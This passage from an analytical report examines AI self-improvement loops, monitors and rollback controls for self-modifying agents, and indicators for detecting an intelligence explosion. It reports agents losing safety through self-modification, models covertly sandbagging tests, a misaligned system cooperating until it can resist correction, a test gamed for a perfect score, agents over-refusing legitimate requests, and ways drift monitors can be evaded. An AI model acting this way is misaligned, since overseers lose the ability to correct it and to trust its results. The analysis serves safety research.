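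A company can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, but they may duplicate work or have to wait for one another's results. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), routine work such as tuning and optimising code can proceed in parallel, while new insights have to come one after another. If so, running more copies would not produce new architectures or training methods any sooner, but faster thinking would. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of successive insights into about four days.

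This distinction changes the threshold. In Jones's equation, having 100 times as many researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 100^λ, which is 10 if λ is 0.5. Having the same researchers work 100 times as fast multiplies it by 100, whatever the value of λ. A company that could turn all its efficiency gains into speed would therefore only need β to be below 1, rather than below λ. The full gain is unlikely, though, because experiments and training runs would still take their usual time.

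Returns to AI labour diminished quickly in METR's speedrun trial, where the agents' progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking the low-hanging apples. But the agents worked alone on one narrow task, and returns may diminish more slowly in a company where people choose the next problem.

### Revenue and other fields of research

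Most of these calculations hold computing power constant, but better AI also brings in money for more chips. Davidson and colleagues model this economic loop together with the links between fields of research, and find that growth becomes explosive if their combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns. In their model, bottlenecks do not change this result as long as task automation advances fast enough.

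Cunningham and colleagues include a similar condition, which can be used to calculate how much revenue would have to contribute. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops must supply the other 0.44 for the total to reach 1. In a simple case where extra revenue buys only training compute and purchases rise in proportion to revenue, one more index point would have to raise revenue by about 7 percent.

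AI companies' revenue has recently tripled each year while the index has risen by about 14 points a year, so revenue has grown nearly 8 percent per point. Taken at face value, this would put the combined loop slightly above the threshold. But revenue also grows because more customers adopt existing models, and companies pay for much of their computing power with investors' money. The economic loop is also slower because it depends on building data centres and chip factories.

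### How precise an estimate would have to be

None of these estimates is precise enough to establish whether the loop is above or below the threshold. Tadepalli's efficiency ratio would fall to 1 if efficiency grew about 6 percent more slowly, and the upper end of its interval is more than five times the lower end. Cunningham and colleagues' result of 0.56 is further from the threshold, but replacing one published estimate of algorithmic progress with another moves it above 1. For software alone, the evidence suggests that the loop was still below the threshold in mid-2026, mainly because people and experiments remained essential.

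In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. No explosion occurred in the fifth of input combinations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

The other quantity is how much more research gets done with better models, which a company could measure by giving comparable research teams models five index points apart. The teams with the better model would get about 1.5 times as much research done at 9 percent per point, and about 2.2 times as much at the 15 percent threshold. Companies could detect a difference of this size if they measured finished improvements to AI systems rather than lines of code or staff impressions.

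## Monitors that watch a single self-modifying system

The loops described so far run through whole companies, but a single program can also form one if it rewrites its own code, instructions or weights and the new version then writes the next. Such a program can become unstable without becoming much more capable. It may lose abilities, including the ability to edit itself, or its behaviour may drift from what its developers approved.

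### Bounded growth and bounded drift

A self-modifying system has bounded growth if its capability never passes some ceiling, and bounded drift if its behaviour never moves more than a set distance from its starting point. It can have either without the other. Suppose an agent solves 50 percent of its test tasks, and its first edit adds 10 points, with each later edit adding half as much as the one before. Its score will never exceed 70 percent. The agent starts by refusing 98 percent of harmful requests, but each edit makes it accept 2 percent of the requests it previously refused. After 34 edits it refuses fewer than half. An alarm based on the growth exponent would not go off, because growth has almost stopped.

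In the opposite case, each edit makes an agent 10 percent faster, and its developers restore the refusal rate to 98 percent before they allow the next edit. Drift stays bounded, but after 50 edits the agent is 117 times as fast.

Drift of the first kind occurs in practice. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked three models through 500 steps of self-training. Their refusal rates fell from 96–99 percent to about 70–75 percent, mostly within the first 200 steps. By the time the drift leveled off, the models were complying roughly nine times as often. In *SEABench* (2026), self-modified agents completed more tasks than unmodified ones in all but one of the combinations tested, but had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 for the unmodified agents. Safety can decline without an attack. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found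 that it declined even when agents learned only from harmless experience.

### The Goal Drift Index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a drift alarm called the Goal Drift Index. It compares a model's current answer to a task with its first answer and combines four signals, each meant to run from 0 to 1:

| Signal | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | the meaning of the two answers, as positions in the model's internal representation | 0.38 |
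| Distributional | the spread of recent answers in that representation | 0.29 |
| Structural | length, number of lines, lists, code blocks | 0.21 |
| Lexical | how often each word or part of a word occurs | 0.12 |

The index is the weighted sum of the signals. The semantic signal is (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine similarity of the two answers, which is 1 if their vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if the answers are unrelated. An answer on an unrelated subject would therefore add only 0.19 to the index through this signal.

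None of the four signals measures goals directly. If a model changes "safe" to "unsafe" in a long answer, the index may hardly move, while a model that replaces a wrong solution with a longer, correct one can score high. Sahoo and colleagues try to tie the index to real drift through calibration. People label a small set of answers as drifted or not, and the weights and threshold are those that best reproduce the labels. The threshold maximizes the F1 score:

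F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of drifted answers that the alarm catches, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A miss counts the same as a false alarm, which is a strange choice for a safety device. Unlike CUSUM, the method does not set a false-alarm rate. The paper describes a separate threshold for each type of task but uses 0.44 for all three. It gives the size of the calibration set as six tasks in one place and 18 in another.

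The process is supposed to stop as soon as any of these conditions holds:

- the index passes its threshold;
- an answer satisfies none of its explicit constraints, such as valid code or no fabrication;
- the estimated risk of losing earlier gains passes a threshold;
- quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row;
- the model reaches the maximum number of cycles, usually 15 to 20.

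The second rule is weak because an answer that fabricates facts but satisfies a single formatting constraint does not trigger it. For the third rule, the monitor fits a straight line to past quality scores and predicts the next one. For example, if the best score so far is 0.80, the predicted score is 0.78, the typical error is 0.04, and a drop of 0.05 from the best score counts as a loss, then the risk of a loss is 23 percent. The reported threshold is about 80 percent, so the rule acts only when a loss is already very likely.

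Sahoo and colleagues tested the monitor on 63 tasks each from HumanEval (writing code), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Task type | Quality at start | Quality at end | Mean drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

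More than half of the violations were fabrications. The average index stayed below 0.44 in every domain, but its standard deviation was 0.12. If the readings followed a bell curve, about a fifth of them would be above the threshold.

These results are hard to credit to the monitor because the experiment had no comparison group without one and the system did not modify itself in any lasting way. A fixed model, Qwen3-8B, received feedback on its last answer and tried again. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5 percent in one place and 91.5 percent in another. It counts 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, although the stopping rules should have ended most runs much earlier. It also attributes 117 losses of earlier gains to one task, even though that task had at most 20 cycles.

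### Whether the drift guarantees hold

The first of the paper's three propositions is that a small change in an answer causes only a small change in measured drift. This follows if each of the four signals has the same property, but the proof only sketches the argument that they do. The proposition concerns the measurement, not the model's goals.

The second bounds drift over many cycles. It assumes that drift in each cycle is at most a constant L times the change in quality, so that

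total drift ≤ initial drift + L × (sum of the absolute changes in quality)

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that if quality varies randomly with no trend, drift after C cycles grows only in proportion to √C. But absolute changes never cancel. If quality moves by 0.05 in a random direction each cycle, the absolute changes sum to 5 after 100 cycles, while the √C formula gives 0.5. A bigger problem is the assumption that drift always changes quality. A drift monitor needs to catch a model whose goals change while its test scores stay the same, and this assumption rules that case out.

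The third proposition says that drift settles at a finite level if L is below 1. It starts from the equation

next drift = L × (current drift + average gain in quality)

With an L of 0.5 and an average gain of 0.02, drift settles at 0.02. But the equation already assumes that half of the existing drift disappears every cycle, and the paper gives no reason why it should. The paper also changes the meaning of L, which converts quality changes into drift in the second proposition but here is the share of old drift that survives each cycle.

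Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index would miss a fault already present in the first answer and that a system designed to evade it might succeed. The index could still flag large changes in output for people to inspect.

### Rolling back bad updates

A monitor can also undo a change. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Barak Or, 2026) describes a controller that tests every training update before accepting it. The controller measures the model's loss on a small fixed set of held-out examples and compares it with a running average of earlier accepted values. If the loss is above the average by no more than a tolerance ε, or is below it, the controller accepts the update and saves a copy of the model. Otherwise it restores the last saved copy.

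Or built this controller for ordinary training, where a single bad update can ruin a run, and tested it on an image classifier and a small language model. At step 120 of 250, he multiplied the gradients, which determine each update, by 300 for ten steps. Over 20 runs, the controller reduced the peak loss and sped up recovery. The extra checks added less than 4.5 percent to the image classifier's training time.

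No accepted update can push the loss more than ε above the running average, so the guarantee against sudden damage is sound. Slow damage can still get through because the average follows the loss upward. If each accepted value moves the average a fraction α of the way toward it, a steady rise of up to αε per step never triggers a rollback. With α at 0.1 and ε at 0.5, the loss could rise by 0.05 per step, or by 5 in 100 steps. Or's long-run bound allows a total rise of ε times the number of steps. The Goal Drift Index avoids this problem by always comparing with the first answer, but it also counts every legitimate improvement as drift, so a self-modifying system would need both comparisons.

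It would also raise problems that ordinary training does not. Restoring a saved copy does not undo what an agent has done outside its own files. An agent that writes its own edits can also keep submitting new ones until one passes. If each harmful edit has an independent 5 percent chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 92 percent.

### Alignment as a feedback-control problem

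Both monitors fit a broader argument that developers could keep a self-improving AI aligned by measuring and correcting its drift, much as a spacecraft bound for Mars corrects its course on the way instead of relying on a perfect launch. Developers would then need only a reasonably well-aligned first system and the means to pull each later version back towards it. This argument responds to a worry in classic alignment theory that the first system would need exactly the right values, because later versions would magnify any error.

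The sensors would be behavioural tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and tools for reading a model's internal workings. Together they must cover every direction in which the model's values could shift. The corrections could be further training, edits to the model's stored knowledge, or changes to its internal activity while it runs. Developers need to know which way each correction shifts the model's values, but they do not need an exact theory of the corrections. They also need a target and a way to measure the distance from it.

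A monitor's speed matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose each round of self-modification enlarges a deviation by 20 percent. Without correction, it grows 38-fold in 20 rounds. If developers apply a correction equal to the deviation at the start of each round, each round leaves only a fifth of it. If their measurement is one round old, the same correction makes the deviation swing back and forth indefinitely. If it is two rounds old, the swings grow by about 18 percent a round. Developers can avoid the delay by pausing the system after each round until the tests are complete, which isn't possible with a rocket in flight.

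Critics of the argument accept that correction is necessary but doubt that it makes the problem much easier. Rocket engineers know the physics of flight, while nobody knows the equations that govern an AI's values or what a safe course would look like. Capability may also jump at thresholds, and corrections that worked for small deviations could then fail.

A more damaging objection concerns the sensors, which have to measure how far a model is from good values. If developers could do this reliably, they could train the model directly towards those values and would have little need for control theory. If the measurement is imperfect, feedback will steer the model towards high scores instead of good values. A related objection is that the first system may already have the wrong goals and cooperate only because it is too weak to gain by resisting. Its readings would then look normal until it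 became capable enough to resist correction. Models have covertly underperformed on some tests, so this kind of sensor failure is a practical concern.

Existing corrections work, but imprecisely. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), agents that turned outside software into tools for themselves rarely refused unsafe projects. A prompt to check safety first raised one model's refusal rate from 7 to 69 percent, but the model still accepted almost a third of the unsafe projects. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* found that agents that learned from past refusals behaved more safely but began to refuse legitimate requests.

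### What self-modifying agents have achieved

*Goedel Machines*, an older paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present goals. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so newer programs make a change and test it.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent built around a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent studies records of its failed tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The program tests each new version and archives it if it can still edit code. Any archived version can become the parent of a later one. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

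*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent rewrite the procedure that produces its edits. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more evidence for each edit by comparing its performance across several tasks or against that of an agent from another branch of the archive.

| System | Test | Edits attempted | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
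| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 80 | 20% | 50% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot (coding in several languages) | 80 | 14% | 38% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 80 | 14% | 34% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 24 | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 24 | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The systems use different language models and subsets of tasks, so the table doesn't rank them. The scores also overstate general improvement. The Mendel agent that gained 42 points on Polyglot gained only 10 on SWE-bench Pro and 13 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two tests it had not evolved on. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one version got a perfect score without solving the problem the test was supposed to measure.

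Progress in these runs was uneven. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent descended from two versions, at rounds 4 and 56, that had scored worse than their parents. A rollback controller with a tight tolerance could have rejected both and lost the improvements that followed. Plateaus can also be temporary. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent system that revises its own organization while searching for better programs. In seven runs, it made no progress until its first revision, and several later plateaus ended after particular revisions.

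### Whether the curves level off

Gains on a fixed test must eventually shrink because the score has a maximum, and *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) states this as a theorem for self-improving agents. The Mendel agent's score of 93.2 percent leaves less than 7 points for all later edits, so a flat curve near the top is weak evidence of whether the agent is still getting better at improving itself.

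More informative experiments vary the agent that does the editing. Gains tapered off quickly when the original Darwin agent made all the edits. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalysed the run and found no sign that better agents make better edits, though the tapering had suggested it. The gain from an edit did not rise with the quality of the agent that made it, and the average gain fell by 2.1 points every 10 generations. Self-editing instead helped by producing working agents more often. On SWE-bench, the share of edits that produced one rose from 43 percent in the first half of the run to 55 percent in the second, while under the fixed editor it fell from 42 to 23 percent. This advantage is limited because a share of 43 percent can rise at most 2.3-fold.

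Hyperagents provide better evidence that a system can learn to improve itself. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The best agents' median accuracy reached 63 percent within 50 rounds with the evolved editing procedure, but stayed at zero with the original one. Part of the gain came from learning to give answers in the required format, without which an agent scores nothing.

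The head start did not clearly lead to a higher final level. After 200 rounds in which the procedure could keep changing, agents that began with the evolved procedure reached 64 percent and agents that began from scratch reached 61 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

In all three systems the underlying language model stays fixed, which may be why the gains run out. A system that retrained its own model could behave differently. Some newer designs also change the test. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators evolve together. This removes the fixed ceiling, but scores from different dates can't be compared, so a monitor would need a separate test that the system can't change.

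In small systems, researchers can estimate gain causally by rerunning the whole process with an older editor and keeping everything else the same. This kind of estimate is missing for AI companies. A monitor could repeat the comparison at intervals and record how many edits work, how much each one adds, and how far behaviour has moved from the approved version.

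## Other indicators of an intelligence explosion compared

Nobody can rerun a whole AI company with an older model, so researchers have looked for indicators that are easier to measure, such as how fast models are improving, AI's share of the research, or how well AI chooses experiments. Companies have also promised to act if AI speeds up their research by more than a set amount.

### Observed acceleration at Anthropic

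The most direct indicator is the pace of progress. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

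The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then comparing their slopes. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made as much progress in one year as it would have in about two at the earlier rate. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

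Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of treating the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's early scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

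METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without this extra help would have been 1.18, so the extra help multiplied the pace by about 1.6.

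Anthropic staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

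Fitting two straight lines can show that the pace changed, but it is a poor test for feedback. Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year. The pace could jump to 19 and stay there, perhaps because of a single new training method, or it could climb steadily from 10 to 28 during the year because each model speeds up work on the next. The index gains 19 points over the year either way. After six months it has gained 9.5 points in the first case and 7.25 in the second, a difference much smaller than the margin of error for a single model on the public index. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, which would fit the second case better.

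The speed-up also depends on the baseline, and METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the example, a normal pace of 12 points a year instead of 10 would reduce the speed-up from 1.9 to 1.6 with the same recent scores. The index could also exaggerate progress because it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, though METR says the index has sometimes understated how much models' real-world abilities have improved.

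METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived. Outsiders can't judge this. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the public version. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

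### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. In an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

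A steady pace of progress does not show that AI contributes little to research. If harder problems make research 30 percent less productive and help from AI makes it 43 percent more productive, the pace stays the same, but taking the AI away would still slow progress by 30 percent.

The pace of progress gives some evidence of the loop's strength. In Burtsev's model, if the pace on a logarithmic index is steady while staff and budgets stay constant, gain equals hardening and R is exactly 1. If staff and budgets grew, as they probably did, they accounted for part of the pace and R was below 1. By the same reasoning, R at Anthropic is above 1 only if AI's help, rather than hiring or spending, explains the rise in pace. Neither company has published enough data for an outsider to calculate R.

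### Metrics of automation

Pace registers the effects of automation only after they reach a finished model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies also track how they do their research. Their 14 metrics include:

- tests of AI on research tasks, and randomized trials that compare people with AI;
- staff surveys about productivity, and records of how researchers spend their time;
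- staff numbers, the division of computing power between uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital;
- the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and lists of what AI systems have permission to do;
- incidents in which AI subverts the research process, and reviews of how well oversight caught errors.

Chan and Padarath's group argue that no single metric tracks automation well and that companies should read several together. For example, a company might use AI for more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in AI-generated research. Either change might be harmless alone, but together they would be alarming. The group defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. A growth-based alarm does not measure this gap, although the gap affects whether people could respond to the alarm competently.

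Companies can report staff numbers, computing power and the capital share relatively easily. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Outside groups could estimate staff numbers and computing power from public sources. METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush have also looked for signs of acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. One advantage of these records is that companies can't redact them.

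Randomized trials would give the best evidence about productivity, but they are becoming harder to run. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 percent slower. It began a larger trial that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. If these are the people who benefit most, the trial underestimates the benefit. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and they couldn't accurately time people who ran several agents at once. Comparing an older AI model with a newer one would avoid the refusals, since nobody would have to work without AI.

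Surveys are easier to run but harder to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The meaning of an answer can also be unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean AI helped as much as getting four hours of work from every employee for each hour they now put in, including time spent in meetings and thinking. It argues that Anthropic's AI is very unlikely to have had that effect.

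### Why the share of code is a weak proxy

The most widely reported automation figure is the share of a company's code that AI writes. It was above 80 percent at Anthropic and above 75 percent at Google DeepMind, but only one of the two companies' models had begun improving faster.

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much of that code matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If total output is eight times as high and AI writes 90 percent of it, people still write 80 percent as much code as before. Most of the AI's code would then add to human work instead of replacing it, and some of it may be tests and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write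 by hand.

Programming is also only part of research. If researchers spend 40 percent of their time on code and AI reduces that to zero, they get at most 1.67 times as much done, unless the extra code also improves the rest of their work. The share of code written by AI also doesn't indicate whether people or AI chose the experiment that the code runs. And because the share can't exceed 100 percent, it changes little near the top. A rise from 90 to 99 percent increases it by only a tenth but cuts the human share by nine tenths.

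The volume of code is more informative, though interpreting it requires assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, an eightfold rise implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The implied gain depends on how important code is to research. If research output is proportional to code^s, with everything else unchanged, eight times as much code doubles output when s is one third but raises it by only about half when s is one fifth.

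### Skill at choosing experiments

A better model could speed up research by choosing more informative experiments, even if it wrote no more code. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure this ability, which they call experimental research taste. The model they test, the Researcher, describes an experiment to a second agent, the Coder, which runs it on a single H100 graphics chip and reports the result. The Researcher then plans the next experiment. The Researcher never writes experimental code, and the Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill have little effect on the comparison.

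The eight private tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt allows 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts with recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task through the same Coder, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

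The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a result that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 20 models in the study, at 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

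But the quality of the final result, relative to the expert's, shows no such acceleration. It doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. The difference may arise because experts make most of their progress early. Suppose an expert scores 80 after 10 hours, 95 after 20 and 100 after 40. A model that ends at 80 has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25, while models that end at 95 and 100 have multipliers of 0.5 and 1. The first doubling takes 15 points and the second only 5, so steady gains in the final score would make the multiplier accelerate. Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with the nearest of three reference systems, which may reduce this effect without removing it.

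The acceleration could still be real and important, because a company that needs half as much computing power for its experiments can run twice as many. It is uncertain whether the skill carries over to a company's own research, because real projects rarely come with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so that models had to build their own measures of success, the multipliers fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant.

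The models also worked in ways that would waste a company's computing power. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance, while the best experts checked this first. Salvaggio describes another study, in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents could build the necessary software but did not recognise when an approach had failed.

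Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found none with a truly new component. The human experts didn't invent anything by that standard either, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. A newer benchmark, *rTaste* (2026), gives agents a published paper and lets them choose what to test next.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

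Companies' safety frameworks use some of these indicators as tripwires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its "High" threshold at AI that helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. Its "Critical" threshold requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or the fivefold speed-up described earlier. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had one threshold for AI use that substantially speeds up progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that could do the work of any of the company's AI research teams at a similar cost.

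Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard such thresholds are to apply. In its public risk report that August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

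METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by METR's Ajeya Cotra, who by November thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own assessment.

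Because the estimate is so close to the limit, whether the alarm goes off depends on who has the burden of proof. METR's November interval of 1.5 to 2.8 sets it off if the company must show that the speed-up is below 2, but not if someone else must show that it is above 2. This problem will grow if the measurements get worse. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its August assessment because its most concrete task-based tests were reaching their limits.

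A higher threshold is easier to recognise but leaves less time to respond. OpenAI's lagging condition requires the fivefold pace to last for several months. If "several" means three, the company will have made the equivalent of 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the condition is met. The framework's alternative condition, a superhuman research scientist, could apply earlier, but it requires judging ability instead of calculating from dates.

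The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* says that experts have not agreed on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause, and it aims to develop thresholds for these decisions with companies and governments. Jackson begins this work in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* by asking how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Such a line would depend on how a company sets up its AI, for example whether an agent may change its own training, and could apply before there was any acceleration to measure.

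### Evaluators inside the companies

Any threshold that uses private data needs someone trustworthy to read that data. In September 2026, Alan Chan, Jack Clark, Jakub Pachocki, Eric Horvitz, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for governments to gain a better view of automated AI research. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that their white paper suggests independent evaluators, mandatory incident reporting, safety requirements for testing powerful systems, and ways to pause certain work. The group considers an intelligence explosion far from certain but warns that there may be little time to act once one begins.

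METR's assessment is a trial of what such evaluators could do. A small team obtained data that no outsider had seen and reached a different conclusion from the company's public report. But the assessment took eleven weeks, and capability that doubles every four months grows by about half in that time, so occasional visits would soon be too slow. Evaluators who stay inside the company could update their estimates whenever a new model finishes training. McCandlish says that Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, separately from METR's assessment.

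An independent evaluator also needs control over what becomes public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence, but could not publish that evidence. A regulator with access to the full version could check METR's reasoning without revealing the details to competitors.

### The indicators side by side

The table compares these indicators with the two feedback alarms. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has been able to test any of the methods on a real intelligence explosion.

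| Indicator | Lead time | Data needed | Dependence on a growth model | Ease of gaming | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent | Early in theory, but reliable estimates can take years | A long record of capability, staff, spending and compute | High | High, through the choice of index and reference date | Growing budgets, changes to the index |
| Reproduction number | Potentially before any visible acceleration | Causal estimates of gain, closure and hardening | High | Moderate, because companies supply most of the data | Inflated estimates of AI's help |
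| Observed acceleration | None, since the pace has already risen | Dated scores, including those of unreleased models | Low | Moderate, through benchmark tuning or withheld models | A slow baseline, a single jump |
| Automation metrics | Possibly months or years | Records of staff, compute, decisions and errors | Low to collect, high to interpret | High for code, lower for audited spending | More AI output without more useful research |
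| TasteVal | Possibly months or years | Private tasks and expert attempts | Low for the score, high for a forecast | Low while the tasks stay secret | Gains that don't carry over to large projects |
| Company thresholds for pace | None or very little | The company's estimate of its speed-up | Low | High if the company judges itself | The same as for observed acceleration |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on what they measure | Continuous access to people and records | None | Low, unless the company withholds data | Depends on the indicators they use |

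The indicators that depend least on theory also give the least warning. Automation metrics and TasteVal might give more warning, but predicting a date from either requires the same uncertain model of the self-improvement loop that the feedback alarms use.

### Inputs for a feedback monitor

Several of these indicators could supply numbers that a feedback monitor lacks. Dated capability scores show how fast capabilities are improving. Records of staff and spending help separate outside growth from feedback. Researchers' time and the results of oversight reviews could show how much of AI's potential help reaches the next model, which Burtsev calls closure.

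TasteVal could provide part of the gain. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch's index. Each point therefore makes experimental compute about 15 percent more productive (ln 2/4.6 = 0.151), if the skill carries over to a company's own experiments. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is almost the same, at 0.154 per point, but the 0.151 must be multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments. If that share were a fifth, the contribution would be 0.03 per point.

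Jaffe and Sherburn combine this contribution with AI's other help. They find that progress in a fully automated laboratory would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If people still accounted for a third of research spending, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. The share of experiments that AI directs could therefore be one of the most useful figures for a company to report, and far more useful than the share of code that AI writes.

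Evaluators may already have had most of the other inputs. According to Mowshowitz, METR's data from Anthropic included algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, which are close to the inputs for Cunningham and colleagues' formula. An evaluator could use them to calculate the strength of the loop privately and publish only the result with its margin of error. The evaluator would still need to compare teams to measure how a better model affects useful research.

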